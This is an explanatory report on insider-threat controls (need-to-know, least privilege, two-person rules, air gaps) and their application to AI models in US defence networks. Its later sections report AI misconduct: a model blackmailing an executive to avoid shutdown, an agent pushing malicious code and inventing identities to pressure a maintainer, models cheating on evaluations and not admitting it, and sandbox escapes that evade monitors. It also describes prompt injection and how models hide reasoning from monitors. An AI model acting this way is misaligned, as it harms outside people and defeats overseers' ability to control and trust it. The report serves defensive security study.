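# Compartmentalization, least privilege and two-person rules for AI in national security systems

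## What are these security rules, and where is AI already working under them?

Compartmentalization, least privilege and the two-person rule are security practices that limit the harm a person with authorized access can do. Security officials call such a person an insider. Intelligence agencies and armed forces rely on these practices, along with a few related rules, because fences and encryption keep out strangers but do little to stop an employee who already has a badge and a password. The US government's definition of insider threat covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so it includes careless employees as well as spies.

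AI models now hold some of the same access. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that agencies should treat a model with access to classified data and cleared staff as an insider in its own right. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. An embedded AI is a model with standing access to an institution's data, networks or staff, so that it can do part of the institution's work. The rules around it are decades older, and most of their designers had people in mind.

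### Six rules and one assumption

Need-to-know is the rule that people with a clearance may see classified information only if their work requires it. For example, an analyst with a top-secret clearance who tracks North Korean shipping may not read reports from a human source in Moscow. The rule grew out of military practice. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, requires a need-to-know, a clearance and a signed nondisclosure agreement for access to classified information.

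Compartmentalization applies the same rule to how an institution organizes its work. It divides information and tasks into separately controlled parts so that a breach of one leaves the others intact. The standard example is the Manhattan Project, whose head, General Leslie Groves, wanted each group to learn only what its job required. The operators who watched the dials on the uranium-separation machines at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know what the machines made. US agencies still give cleared staff access to the most sensitive intelligence one compartment at a time.

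Least privilege is the computer science principle that every program and user should run with only the permissions the job needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* and gave the military need-to-know rule as an example. Least privilege is broader than need-to-know because it governs what someone may do as well as what they may read. For example, a supply clerk on a warship can edit the spare-parts database but cannot install software on the server that holds it. Current practice adds a time limit, so a technician's administrator rights expire when the repair is over.

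Separation of duties comes from bookkeeping. The officer who orders fuel for a base does not also sign for the delivery and approve the payment, so a theft takes at least two dishonest people. Saltzer and Schroeder listed a related principle, separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is more secure than a lock that needs one, because a single theft, trick or mistake cannot open it. Their examples were the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only when two people give the correct command.

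That nuclear practice is the two-person rule, or dual authorization. Two authorized people must take part in the same dangerous act, and each must be able to recognize when the other does something wrong, so a second person's presence alone is not enough. In the launch centre of a Minuteman missile, two officers turn their keys together at stations too far apart for one person to reach both. Custodians of top-secret cryptographic keys store them in a safe with two combination locks, and nobody knows both combinations.

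A system is air-gapped when it has no network connection to the networks outside it. The first classified computers were air-gapped because there was no network to join, and the gap became a deliberate rule once the armed forces started linking computers together. An analyst who wants a public news photograph on a top-secret workstation cannot download it directly, so somebody has to bring it across on a disc or through an approved transfer device.

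All six rules assume that some trusted insider will eventually fail. Background checks make a failure less likely, while these rules mostly limit the damage. If an agency splits its files into ten equal compartments, a leaker with access to one can expose only a tenth of the files. The two-person rule also makes failure less likely. If one officer in a hundred would misuse a launch key, and officers' failings are independent, only one pair in ten thousand would consist of two such officers. But officers who share a grievance, a faulty manual or a blackmailer can fail at the same time, which engineers call a correlated failure, and the second officer then adds much less protection than the arithmetic suggests.

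### The systems and their levels

These rules apply most strictly to what US law calls national security systems. These are information systems, run by an agency or its contractor, that handle classified information or support intelligence, cryptologic work, military command or weapons. Routine payroll and personnel systems fall outside the definition unless they hold classified data. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on a 2026 presidential memorandum describes a revived Committee on National Security Systems, with power to issue binding security directives to every owner of such a system. The committee could plausibly issue a government-wide rule for embedded AI.

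The Pentagon uses three main networks. NIPRNet carries unclassified traffic and connects to the internet. SIPRNet carries information up to secret, and JWICS carries top-secret intelligence. SIPRNet and JWICS are air-gapped from outside networks, but each is a large network with users in many countries.

Most AI models come as cloud services, which have a separate scale of Impact Levels. Level 5, or IL5, is the highest authorization for sensitive unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Much of that data is "controlled unclassified information", such as personnel files or technical drawings, which the government restricts without classifying. IL6 covers data up to secret. Sources describe IL7 differently. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it a semi-official term for the most highly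 classified systems, while Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) says only that it covers "highly restricted data". In practice, people use IL7 for top-secret environments.

### What is running there

The largest deployment is at IL5. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website through which its roughly three million service members, civilians and contractors can use commercial AI models. Google's Gemini came first, and Vincent reported the arrival of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok, the model first built by Elon Musk's xAI, at the end of August 2026. The platform had 1.2 million users in April, according to an official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), and 1.7 million by early July, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). In September more than 2 million people, about two thirds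 of the eligible workforce, used it in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). If the earlier figures count everyone who had ever used the platform, as the department's own releases suggest, use grew by more than a direct comparison of these numbers shows.

A widely used AI system can still have limited access to users' data and other software. One official complained in September that GenAI.mil could not work inside their email inbox and had no interface through which other software could call its models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

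An agent is an AI model that can take actions through software tools, such as running commands or sending messages, as well as answer questions. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* announced a tool that lets any of the department's three million personnel build an agent without writing code. (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Staff built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks and ran them 1.1 million times, an official told Breaking Defense (*Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*, 2026). That averages about eleven runs per agent, and since a popular agent may run thousands of times a week, many of the others probably hardly ran at all.

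Later counts disagree. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* reported "hundreds of thousands" of agents in May, as did a June notice (Department of War, 2026), but in July the department's chief AI officer still put the figure at more than 100,000. All three counts cover software that ordinary staff assembled themselves, under an authorization to operate at IL5, and none separates agents in daily use from abandoned experiments.

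AI has a shorter history on classified networks, and less of it is public. Anthropic's Claude was the first large language model known to work on them, after the company met the Pentagon's security requirements in late 2024. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) to put their AI on IL6 and IL7 networks. The list includes suppliers of chips and cloud computing as well as model makers, so it does not mean eight rival models. Breaking Defense pointed out that the announcement gave no availability dates.

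By September, people working on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining battlefield data, were using ChatGPT and Grok, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. About 90% of classified work had by then moved off Claude, which the Pentagon was removing after a dispute over contract limits. The models on classified networks can therefore change within months while the access and workflows around them stay in place.

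An October 2026 Department of War memorandum orders a trial of AI-aided tools for classifying and declassifying documents, with a limited version due within 180 days, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. The department has a backlog of around 140 million paper pages and a high rate of classification errors, which makes such tools attractive. But need-to-know starts from a person's judgement of how sensitive a document is, and these tools would help form that judgement.

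France started earlier and runs more of the system itself. Its armed forces ministry opened a platform called GenIAl.intradef in December 2024, with a chatbot and tools for translation and summaries, according to LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI*. The platform runs on the ministry's infrastructure and uses open-weight models, which an organization can download and run without the developer. It passed 100,000 users at the end of 2025. In December 2025 the ministry also signed a framework agreement with the French company Mistral AI, open to all the armed forces and to affiliated bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission. Mistral will host its models on French infrastructure and train them further on defence data, according to CNA's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*. Neither party has said whether those models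 will be added to GenIAl.intradef.

### Answering, advising, acting

The harm a model can do depends partly on which network it runs on and how its output is used. In early 2026, Claude's classified work was mostly summarizing large volumes of information for people to read. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, described it in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* as more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It sat on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places and was not connected to anything that could launch a weapon.

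A model advises when its output informs a decision that a person makes. Reuters' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* (2026) reports that troops use AI for planning, logistics and targeting. A wrong answer in those tasks does more harm than a bad summary. Some suppliers use contracts to try to keep a person between the model's advice and the action. OpenAI bars the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions, and describes its role as helping to inform such decisions, according to a statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). How much protection the person adds depends on how closely they check the advice, because an officer who approves every recommendation unread has in effect let the model decide. Kahn's research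 concerns automation bias, the tendency of operators to delegate too much to machines.

A model acts when its output changes something without a person carrying out the step. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reported that the command is building agents to run, defend and attack networks, so far with a human in the loop for all of this work. Many of the agents on GenAI.mil do less than the word "agent" implies. Some of the most popular draft after-action reports or staff estimates, which a human is supposed to review before submitting. For security purposes, that is closer to advising than acting.

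### How an embedded AI does harm

The model can misread an instruction or misjudge a situation, even when no enemy is involved and it has no goal that conflicts with the task. Breaking Defense relays a commercial case in which an Amazon agent called Kiro reportedly tried to upgrade a software service by deleting it and starting again, without asking anyone, and caused a 13-hour outage. On a classified network, an error might be a "spill", the accidental release of information to people or systems not authorized to have it.

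The model can be hijacked, meaning an outsider steers it. The typical method is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model treats the text as an instruction. The attacker needs no password because the model already has access.

A model can also be misaligned, pursuing goals or behaving in ways its developers and users did not intend. Pistillo and colleagues list research settings in which models have blackmailed people, sabotaged work, tried to copy themselves elsewhere or tried to disable their own oversight. They add that behaviour in tests built to provoke it may not carry over to deployment. Misalignment is still the hardest of the three to plan for, because a model with a goal of its own may hide what it is doing.

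A clumsy agent, a hijacked one and a misaligned one can look identical from outside. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) describes a WIRED investigation of a coding agent that a contractor allegedly connected to a Pentagon system on NIPRNet. The agent reportedly had administrative access for about two months and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an external website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations to be without merit. The website had a known flaw that let attackers inject instructions into coding agents, but there is no public evidence that anyone used it. If the transfer happened as described, any of the three kinds of agent could have left the same entry in the network's logs, and each would need a different repair.

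## How well have the rules contained human insiders?

The rules have a mixed record with people. In the best-documented American cases, they did not stop a determined insider from taking secrets, though they sometimes limited what that person could reach. Official investigators usually found that the relevant rule already existed but staff were not applying it.

These cases are a skewed sample because inspectors write reports after disasters, and an employee who thought about selling secrets but found the files locked leaves nothing to investigate. The cases can show how the rules fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

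### Four people with authorized access

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spied for Moscow in three separate periods between 1979 and 2001. He betrayed dozens of human sources, at least three of whom the Soviet Union executed, according to *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2003). Need-to-know was in force throughout, but while he was assigned to a criminal squad in New York, he spent hours in a closed file room reading Soviet espionage files unrelated to his job. In the late 1990s he held an undemanding liaison post at the State Department, where the FBI gave him a computer connected to its case files. He ran thousands of searches, some for his own name and address to see whether he was under suspicion. The system could log searches, but the FBI reviewed the logs only after an allegation of wrongdoing.

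Need-to-know did little to limit Hanssen. The FBI had meant to keep documents about its hunt for a Russian mole off the shared system, but staff uploaded many of them anyway, and he found the investigation in the spring of 1999. The lax controls also hurt investigators, who start with only ten suspects if only ten people know a secret. In 1986 the FBI learned that the Soviets had arrested its two most important sources, and a task force tried to establish who at the bureau had known about them. The records were too poor to tell, so it investigated nobody. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) points out that the FBI identified Hanssen in late 2000 through evidence from a Russian source, not through routine monitoring.

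Chelsea Manning was an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq. In 2009 and 2010 she copied hundreds of thousands of files from SIPRNet, the military's secret-level network, onto CDs and gave them to WikiLeaks. Her job required access to SIPRNet, but nothing restricted her to material about Iraq, so she could read cables from American embassies worldwide. The air gap kept outsiders off the network but didn't stop an analyst from carrying files out on a disc. The separation by classification level worked better. None of the quarter of a million diplomatic cables was top secret, because the State Department sent its most sensitive messages through other channels.

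After the leak, the military began requiring a second person, in some cases, to watch anyone copying data from a secure network onto portable media, according to a press account reposted by the blog Briskinfosec (2013). Officials also planned to monitor the networks more closely, but the blog emptywheel notes that three years later this monitoring had not reached the National Security Agency site in Hawaii where Edward Snowden worked.

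Snowden, a contractor who maintained computer systems for the NSA, removed more than 1.5 million classified documents, according to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016). He needed no advanced skills because the NSA's classified networks already had bulk download tools for administrators. His job included moving large batches of files between servers, so the copying didn't set off an alarm. When a fellow administrator asked why his personal drive was so full, Snowden gave an answer that fitted his duties.

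Some limits held against Edward Snowden for a while. In 2010 the CIA refused him access to its information because of a warning on his security record. At the NSA some material was closed to his account, so he asked several co-workers for their credentials and used those. One co-worker later lost a clearance and resigned. The House Intelligence Committee concluded that a few simple measures would have greatly reduced or stopped the theft. These included disabling removable media on most workstations and requiring two people for each transfer to such media. The committee's technical judgement is plausible, because each measure would have blocked or exposed a step he took. However, the committee was openly hostile to Snowden, and its staff did not interview him or his NSA co-workers directly.

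Jack Teixeira maintained computers for an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He had access to JWICS, the top-secret network, to keep it running. The Department of the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) makes clear that this work did not require him to read the intelligence on the network, but his login let him read it anyway. Some of his colleagues believed that a clearance and a login entitled them to read anything they could find. His unit had added to this confusion by encouraging technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered.

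The FBI estimated that Teixeira began posting secrets on the chat platform Discord as early as February 2022. From that summer, members of his unit noticed him reading intelligence reports, copying something onto a sticky note and citing suspiciously detailed facts in a briefing. Supervisors twice ordered him to stop but left his access in place. Three people knew they had to report the incidents in full but did not, and some members of the unit feared that security officials might "overreact". The inspector general estimated that a proper report could have shortened the leak by several months. Defense One (2023) reported that the Air Force disciplined 15 people, from staff sergeant to colonel. Teixeira worried that someone would catch him transcribing documents at work, but instead of stopping, he took them home and photographed them.

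### The people who run the systems

Three of these four had jobs that involved running or repairing information systems. Snowden and Teixeira were technicians, and Hanssen had earlier managed the counterintelligence database of the FBI's New York office. Least privilege is hard to apply to such people because someone who can repair a system can often read what is on it. They also know which actions the system records. Snowden, for example, knew that the NSA logged what users did on ordinary desktop computers connected to the network.

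In June 2013 the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told Congress that the agency might adopt a two-person rule, requiring two people to be present before anyone opened highly sensitive data, even for system maintenance. The two would need comparable authority and experience, according to Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions*. A trainee watching an expert type commands might not notice that one of them was copying files. The rule would affect many people, because the NSA then had roughly 1,000 system administrators with access to top-secret information, according to Simeone's *NSA Chief*. The House committee later directed the agency to apply a two-person rule to its highest tier of administrators and to some in the tier below.

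Three years later the rule was only partly in place. The Department of Defense Inspector General audited seven of the 40 security measures that the NSA adopted after Snowden and found in August 2016 that two were working, two were partly done and three were not effective. Two-person control over data centres and machine rooms was among those partly done. At three of the four sites they visited, auditors saw unlocked server racks, so anyone already in the room could reach the equipment.

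The NSA had also promised to cut the number of people with privileged access, meaning more access than ordinary work on the system requires. Before Snowden's leak, the agency did not know how many such users it had. It had tracked them by hand in a spreadsheet that it no longer possessed. After the leak, it withdrew privileges from some users and made them reapply, then reported the measure as complete. The number of privileged users rose steadily afterwards. NSA managers replied that they had acted urgently after a serious breach and that no set of controls could eliminate insider risk. Both points are fair, but neither explains why the agency reported the reduction as complete when it had not happened.

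Most of the figures in the public version of the audit are blacked out. The audit shows that the NSA was slow to carry out its own rule, but it contains no evidence on whether the rule ever stopped anyone where it was in operation.

### How a nuclear procedure wore away

A rule can also lapse when nobody involved is disloyal. On 30 August 2007, a B-52 flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads under one wing. The crew thought all the cruise missiles on board were inert. Senator Carl Levin, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said at a hearing that nobody missed the warheads for more than 36 hours (*Air Force Nuclear Security*, 2008).

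Four groups should have caught the mistake: the team that opened the storage building, the convoy crew, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew. Each had to verify what the missiles contained, and none did so properly, according to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008). The mistake began when planners swapped one rack of missiles for another but the daily work documents still listed the original rack, which still had its warheads. An officer in the aircrew then inspected only one of the two racks on the bomber, the one without nuclear warheads, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*.

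This was a correlated failure, like two launch officers relying on the same faulty manual. Everyone believed the missiles were inert, and each group could assume the previous group had checked them, so the later checks added little protection beyond the first.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, traced how the procedure had eroded. Crews once recorded serial numbers and signed a form whenever a weapon changed hands, but the Air Force stopped requiring this for bomber weapons while keeping it for warheads on intercontinental missiles. Placards and orange cones once marked the inert missiles, but by 2007 Minot used a single sheet of paper. The check inside the storage building was supposed to take about 45 minutes and finish before any other work began, but the convoy crew had started hitching up the trailer during the check to save time. Nobody above the base's wing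 had properly reviewed these changes.

Each shortcut saved time and had no visible downside. As long as the missiles really were inert, a crew that skipped the check got the same result as a crew that did it. Inspections were supposed to expose such shortcuts, but they had been scaled back too. Some required a unit to prepare only one aircraft. *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that General Larry Welch, who led the board's investigation, told senators the scope had become "too thin". More frequent inspections were not an obvious solution, since by 2011 the board was recommending fewer inspections of nuclear units, according to Kristensen's *Defense Science Board*.

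Investigators blamed declining attention to nuclear work after the Cold War. An Air Force review also cited the strain of 17 years of continuous operations, so peacetime habit may be only part of the explanation, and war can also lead people to follow rules less strictly.

The procedure worked after the flight. The bomber had stood on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours when a convoy crew made the required check and found the warheads. An Air Force general told the Senate that airmen had custody of the weapons throughout and that there was never an unsafe condition. Levin was less reassured, because in an emergency the pilots might have dropped the missiles without knowing that they held warheads.

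### Did sharing cause the leaks?

Until 2001, the usual complaint about compartments was that they withheld too much information. The best-known example comes from the 9/11 Commission. In January 2000 the CIA knew that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had a US visa. In March it learned that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The FBI did not begin searching for the two men until late August 2001, and both were among the hijackers in the attacks of 11 September.

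In its 2004 report, the commission called for agencies to replace a "need-to-know" culture with a "need-to-share" one. Need-to-know depends on predicting who will need a piece of information, which the commission thought was often impossible with terrorist plots. Wider access to files would not by itself have fixed two other failures. FBI staff had misunderstood legal limits on passing intelligence to criminal investigators, and no single official was in charge of the case.

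Agencies shared more information after 2001, and a popular account blames the later leaks on that change. That explanation fits Manning's case well. Manning, an Army analyst in Iraq, could copy the State Department's cables only because the department had put them in a database that SIPRNet users could search. The department drew the same conclusion and cut the database's link to SIPRNet after the leak.

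The push to share information explains the other cases less well. Hanssen did most of his damage in the 1980s, long before that push, when the FBI guarded information from other agencies but left its own file rooms open. Snowden got much of his material through an administrator's privileges, which somebody would have had on a closed network too. Sharing did let him take more, because he also copied classified web pages belonging to other agencies. Teixeira got his access through his maintenance job, and JWICS would have needed technicians under the old policy too.

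Sharing therefore seems to have affected how much one disloyal person could take more than whether someone would take it. The move from paper to searchable networks had a similar effect. The Air Force inspector general noted that need-to-know traditionally relies on whoever holds a document to decide who else may see it, which no longer works when users can search for it themselves. An agency can share widely and still log searches and block disc drives, but the agencies in these cases had mostly shared widely without finishing those safeguards.

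The benefits of sharing are just as hard to measure. In 2013 Alexander credited the country's relative safety since 2001 to agencies' efforts to "better connect the dots". But he was defending the NSA's surveillance programmes at the time, and nobody can observe the attacks that would otherwise have happened.

Compartments can also keep warnings about an insider from the people who need them. The FBI spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer for Hanssen's crimes, and it made Hanssen harder to find by not keeping the CIA informed about other espionage cases. Teixeira's background check turned up negative information that his unit never received.

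### What the written rules depended on

Much of the protection in these institutions came from outside the access rules. Agencies screened people before hiring them, colleagues could notice odd behaviour, and the threat of prison could deter would-be spies. The rules depend on these safeguards. A two-person rule, for example, does little unless the second person is willing to report the first.

Screening caught none of the four in time. Hanssen had one background reinvestigation in 25 years and never took a polygraph test. Graves notes that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who also spied for Moscow, passed his polygraphs, so more testing might not have helped much. Snowden passed one too, after an inconclusive first attempt. The investigators who renewed his clearance in 2011 never spoke to his former CIA supervisor.

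Colleagues were better at noticing warning signs than their institutions were at responding to them. In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. The supervisor dismissed the concern, and the FBI had no procedure requiring him to pass it on. Teixeira's unit did have reporting rules, but people who knew the rules still kept quiet.

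Fear of punishment is harder to assess because it leaves little trace when it works. Hanssen told investigators that if he had expected a high risk of detection, "I would never have done it". He also said that a serious requirement to disclose his finances would have deterred him most. A convicted spy has reasons to blame his employer's lax security, but Hanssen's behaviour partly supports his account. He deposited money from Moscow in an account under his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters, and he kept checking the case files to see whether anyone was looking for him. An AI model has no bank account and cannot go to prison, so an agency that gives it access may have to rely more on written rules than the FBI did.

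## What is different when the insider is an AI?

The access rules are based on many assumptions about insiders, most of which are false for an AI model. Some differences make a model harder to contain than a disloyal analyst, while others give its overseers powers that no security office had over Hanssen or Snowden.

### Assumptions that fit people

A clearance belongs to one named person, but a model is a file of numbers, called weights, and an agency can run hundreds of copies of it at once. The copies start out identical, but each works on its own task and keeps its own record of what it has read. Blocking one copy leaves the rest running, while blocking the model stops the work of every copy.

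Agents can also take over each other's accounts. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running agents on a hacking challenge. One of them posted public messages offering to collaborate with the others, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Actions logged under one account may therefore come from more than one agent.

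The rules also assume that an insider works at human speed. Teixeira copied details by hand, so his unit had months to notice. An analyst who needs five minutes per report gets through about a hundred in a working day, and a model can process that many in a few minutes. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, expect AI insiders to have access to more information than human ones on average, because organizations adopt AI partly to process large volumes of data. A model could finish stealing information long before a weekly log review that might catch a human thief halfway through.

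Human forgetfulness gives compartments some extra protection. An analyst who moves to a new post remembers the gist of old files but few of the exact figures. A model can reproduce the exact text of something it read earlier in a task, then lose all of it when the session ends. If a task grows too long for the model to hold at once, software condenses the record into a summary. The model then has only the summary to work from, even if it contains errors or omits a warning.

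Fear of punishment has no clear equivalent in an AI. Martin and Mercer note that nobody has settled whether an AI can be meaningfully accountable, or who should answer for its actions if it can't. They suggest aiming deterrence at outsiders who might plant or manipulate a model. Threats against the model could backfire, since in one well-known experiment a model facing shutdown responded with blackmail.

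Vetting has rough equivalents for AI. A background investigator looks at a candidate's debts, travel and associates. For a model, an agency can ask who trained it, on what data, and how it performed in tests. Developers publish some of this in model cards, which Martin and Mercer compare to a CV. Martin and Mercer also suggest that a body such as AISI could keep something like a criminal record for AI systems. That would be useful because developers write their own model cards and, as Martin and Mercer point out, AI companies fund much of the research on AI safety.

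Checking an insider once at the start isn't enough, whether the insider is a person or an AI. Most known human insiders turned against their employer after joining it. A model's behaviour can also change when its developer updates it or when well-meaning staff gradually rewrite its instructions, even though its account name and permissions may stay the same.

The two-person rule depends on colleagues rarely failing in the same way at the same time, which is a weak assumption for two copies of one model. Insider programmes also rely on people to report their own lapses, and models have so far been poor at this. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes tests in which models could use software tools to report their own misbehaviour to an AI or human monitor. They did so in only about 16% of the cases that warranted it, and never when the misbehaviour was serious.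 When given stronger instructions to use the tools, the models used them more often but still never reported serious misbehaviour.

Asking a model directly whether it cheated works only slightly better. AISI ran five leading models through 475 test runs each and found that all five cheated, for instance by looking up answers online or working around network restrictions. When researchers asked afterwards, the models both described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). More capable models did not cheat more often than weaker ones, so AISI suspects that the cheating comes mostly from how developers train models. AISI treats its count of cheating as a lower bound because the software it used to search the transcripts may have missed some cases.

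### New powers for the defender

An agent acts through software, so its operator can record every command it runs and every message it sends. In 1986 the FBI could not establish who had known about its two lost sources. AISI, by contrast, had complete records of all 122 runs in its July tests and could list each thing the agents had done wrong.

Somebody still has to read the records in time. The misconduct in those tests began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the tests as they ran. The FBI had similarly failed to read the logs of Hanssen's searches in time.

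An operator can also erase what a model has learned during a task by ending the session and starting a fresh copy. This is an advantage over human employees, who can't forget a file on demand. But restarting doesn't remove anything the model has written elsewhere. The messages that later agents found in July were on GitHub, a public website for sharing code, so restarting an agent would not have removed them.

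Because a model can be copied, investigators can also rerun an incident. They can put the same model back in the same situation, change one fact and see whether it acts differently. They can also examine some of the model's internal activity, whereas the FBI had no comparable way to examine Hanssen's thoughts. Graves describes an Anthropic technique that translates some of this activity into ordinary language. In one case, a model called Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the translation suggested that it was considering how to avoid detection. A review of its answers alone might have missed this.

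An AI's access is also easier to revoke. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert. Teixeira's supervisors twice told him to stop reading intelligence but left his login active. However, an agency that has built its daily work around a model will find that model harder to switch off than a test run. In September 2026, the Pentagon still had about a tenth of its classified AI work on Claude, which it was trying to remove. Revoking access also doesn't correct analysis the model has already influenced.

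Monitoring is meant to catch misconduct before anyone has to investigate it. Developers commonly use one AI model to check another's actions and the reasoning text it writes as it works, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many of these techniques are new and that researchers don't yet understand their limits well.

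Reasoning text is useful only if a model has to write its reasoning down. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December study, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without showing any working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

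AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected version, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. AISI excluded runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which were 64% of its runs across the tests. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, about one run in six ended in an undetected escape. The researchers had told the model to try and switched off its safeguards, so the result measures ability more than inclination. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, which suggests that stronger sandboxes also make escapes easier to detect.

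### What models have done with access

Anthropic ran the best-known early experiment in June 2025. As Graves recounts it, researchers gave Claude control of an email account at a fictional company. Claude learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic then tried similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers. Most showed some tendency to blackmail, and in other scenarios models leaked confidential information.

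Martin and Mercer called a similar blackmail test contrived because it gave the model something like a survival goal and no ethical way to achieve it. By May 2026, Anthropic was reporting a blackmail rate "near zero" for a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It showed that a model could misuse legitimate access without an attacker telling it to, but it is weak evidence of how often this would happen in an office.

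AISI's July tests provide stronger evidence because they involved real people. AISI was measuring how well seven models could attack a simulated computer network. It gave them internet access so they could download tools, and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against outside people and organizations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in a set of 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

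In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. This is a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people will install. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The test conditions explain some of this behaviour. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by permitted means. The situation in those runs resembled that of an employee who has a deadline and no approved way to meet it, though few employees would invent several people to get a document signed. But Mythos 5 also broke the rules in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

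In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the worst case to see what would have stopped the model. They took the summary the model was working from just before it submitted the code, added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. In separate runs, they asked it directly whether the attack was acceptable.

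After about four such additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An agency that questioned this model about the rules, as it might question a candidate for a clearance, could get good answers but learn little about what the model would do halfway through a long task.

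The researchers attribute the gap partly to "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 often justified its attack by claiming, on poor evidence, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They suspect that training had too strongly rewarded finishing tasks, but they lacked the training records to confirm it.

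They then tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with an outside target the model had no permission to attack. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to such a target and, for the runs in which it did not, the main reason found in its reasoning text.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
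| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |

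Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles. A more capable model with the same tendencies might get past them. An agency choosing between the two would need to know why each model got its score, as well as the score itself.

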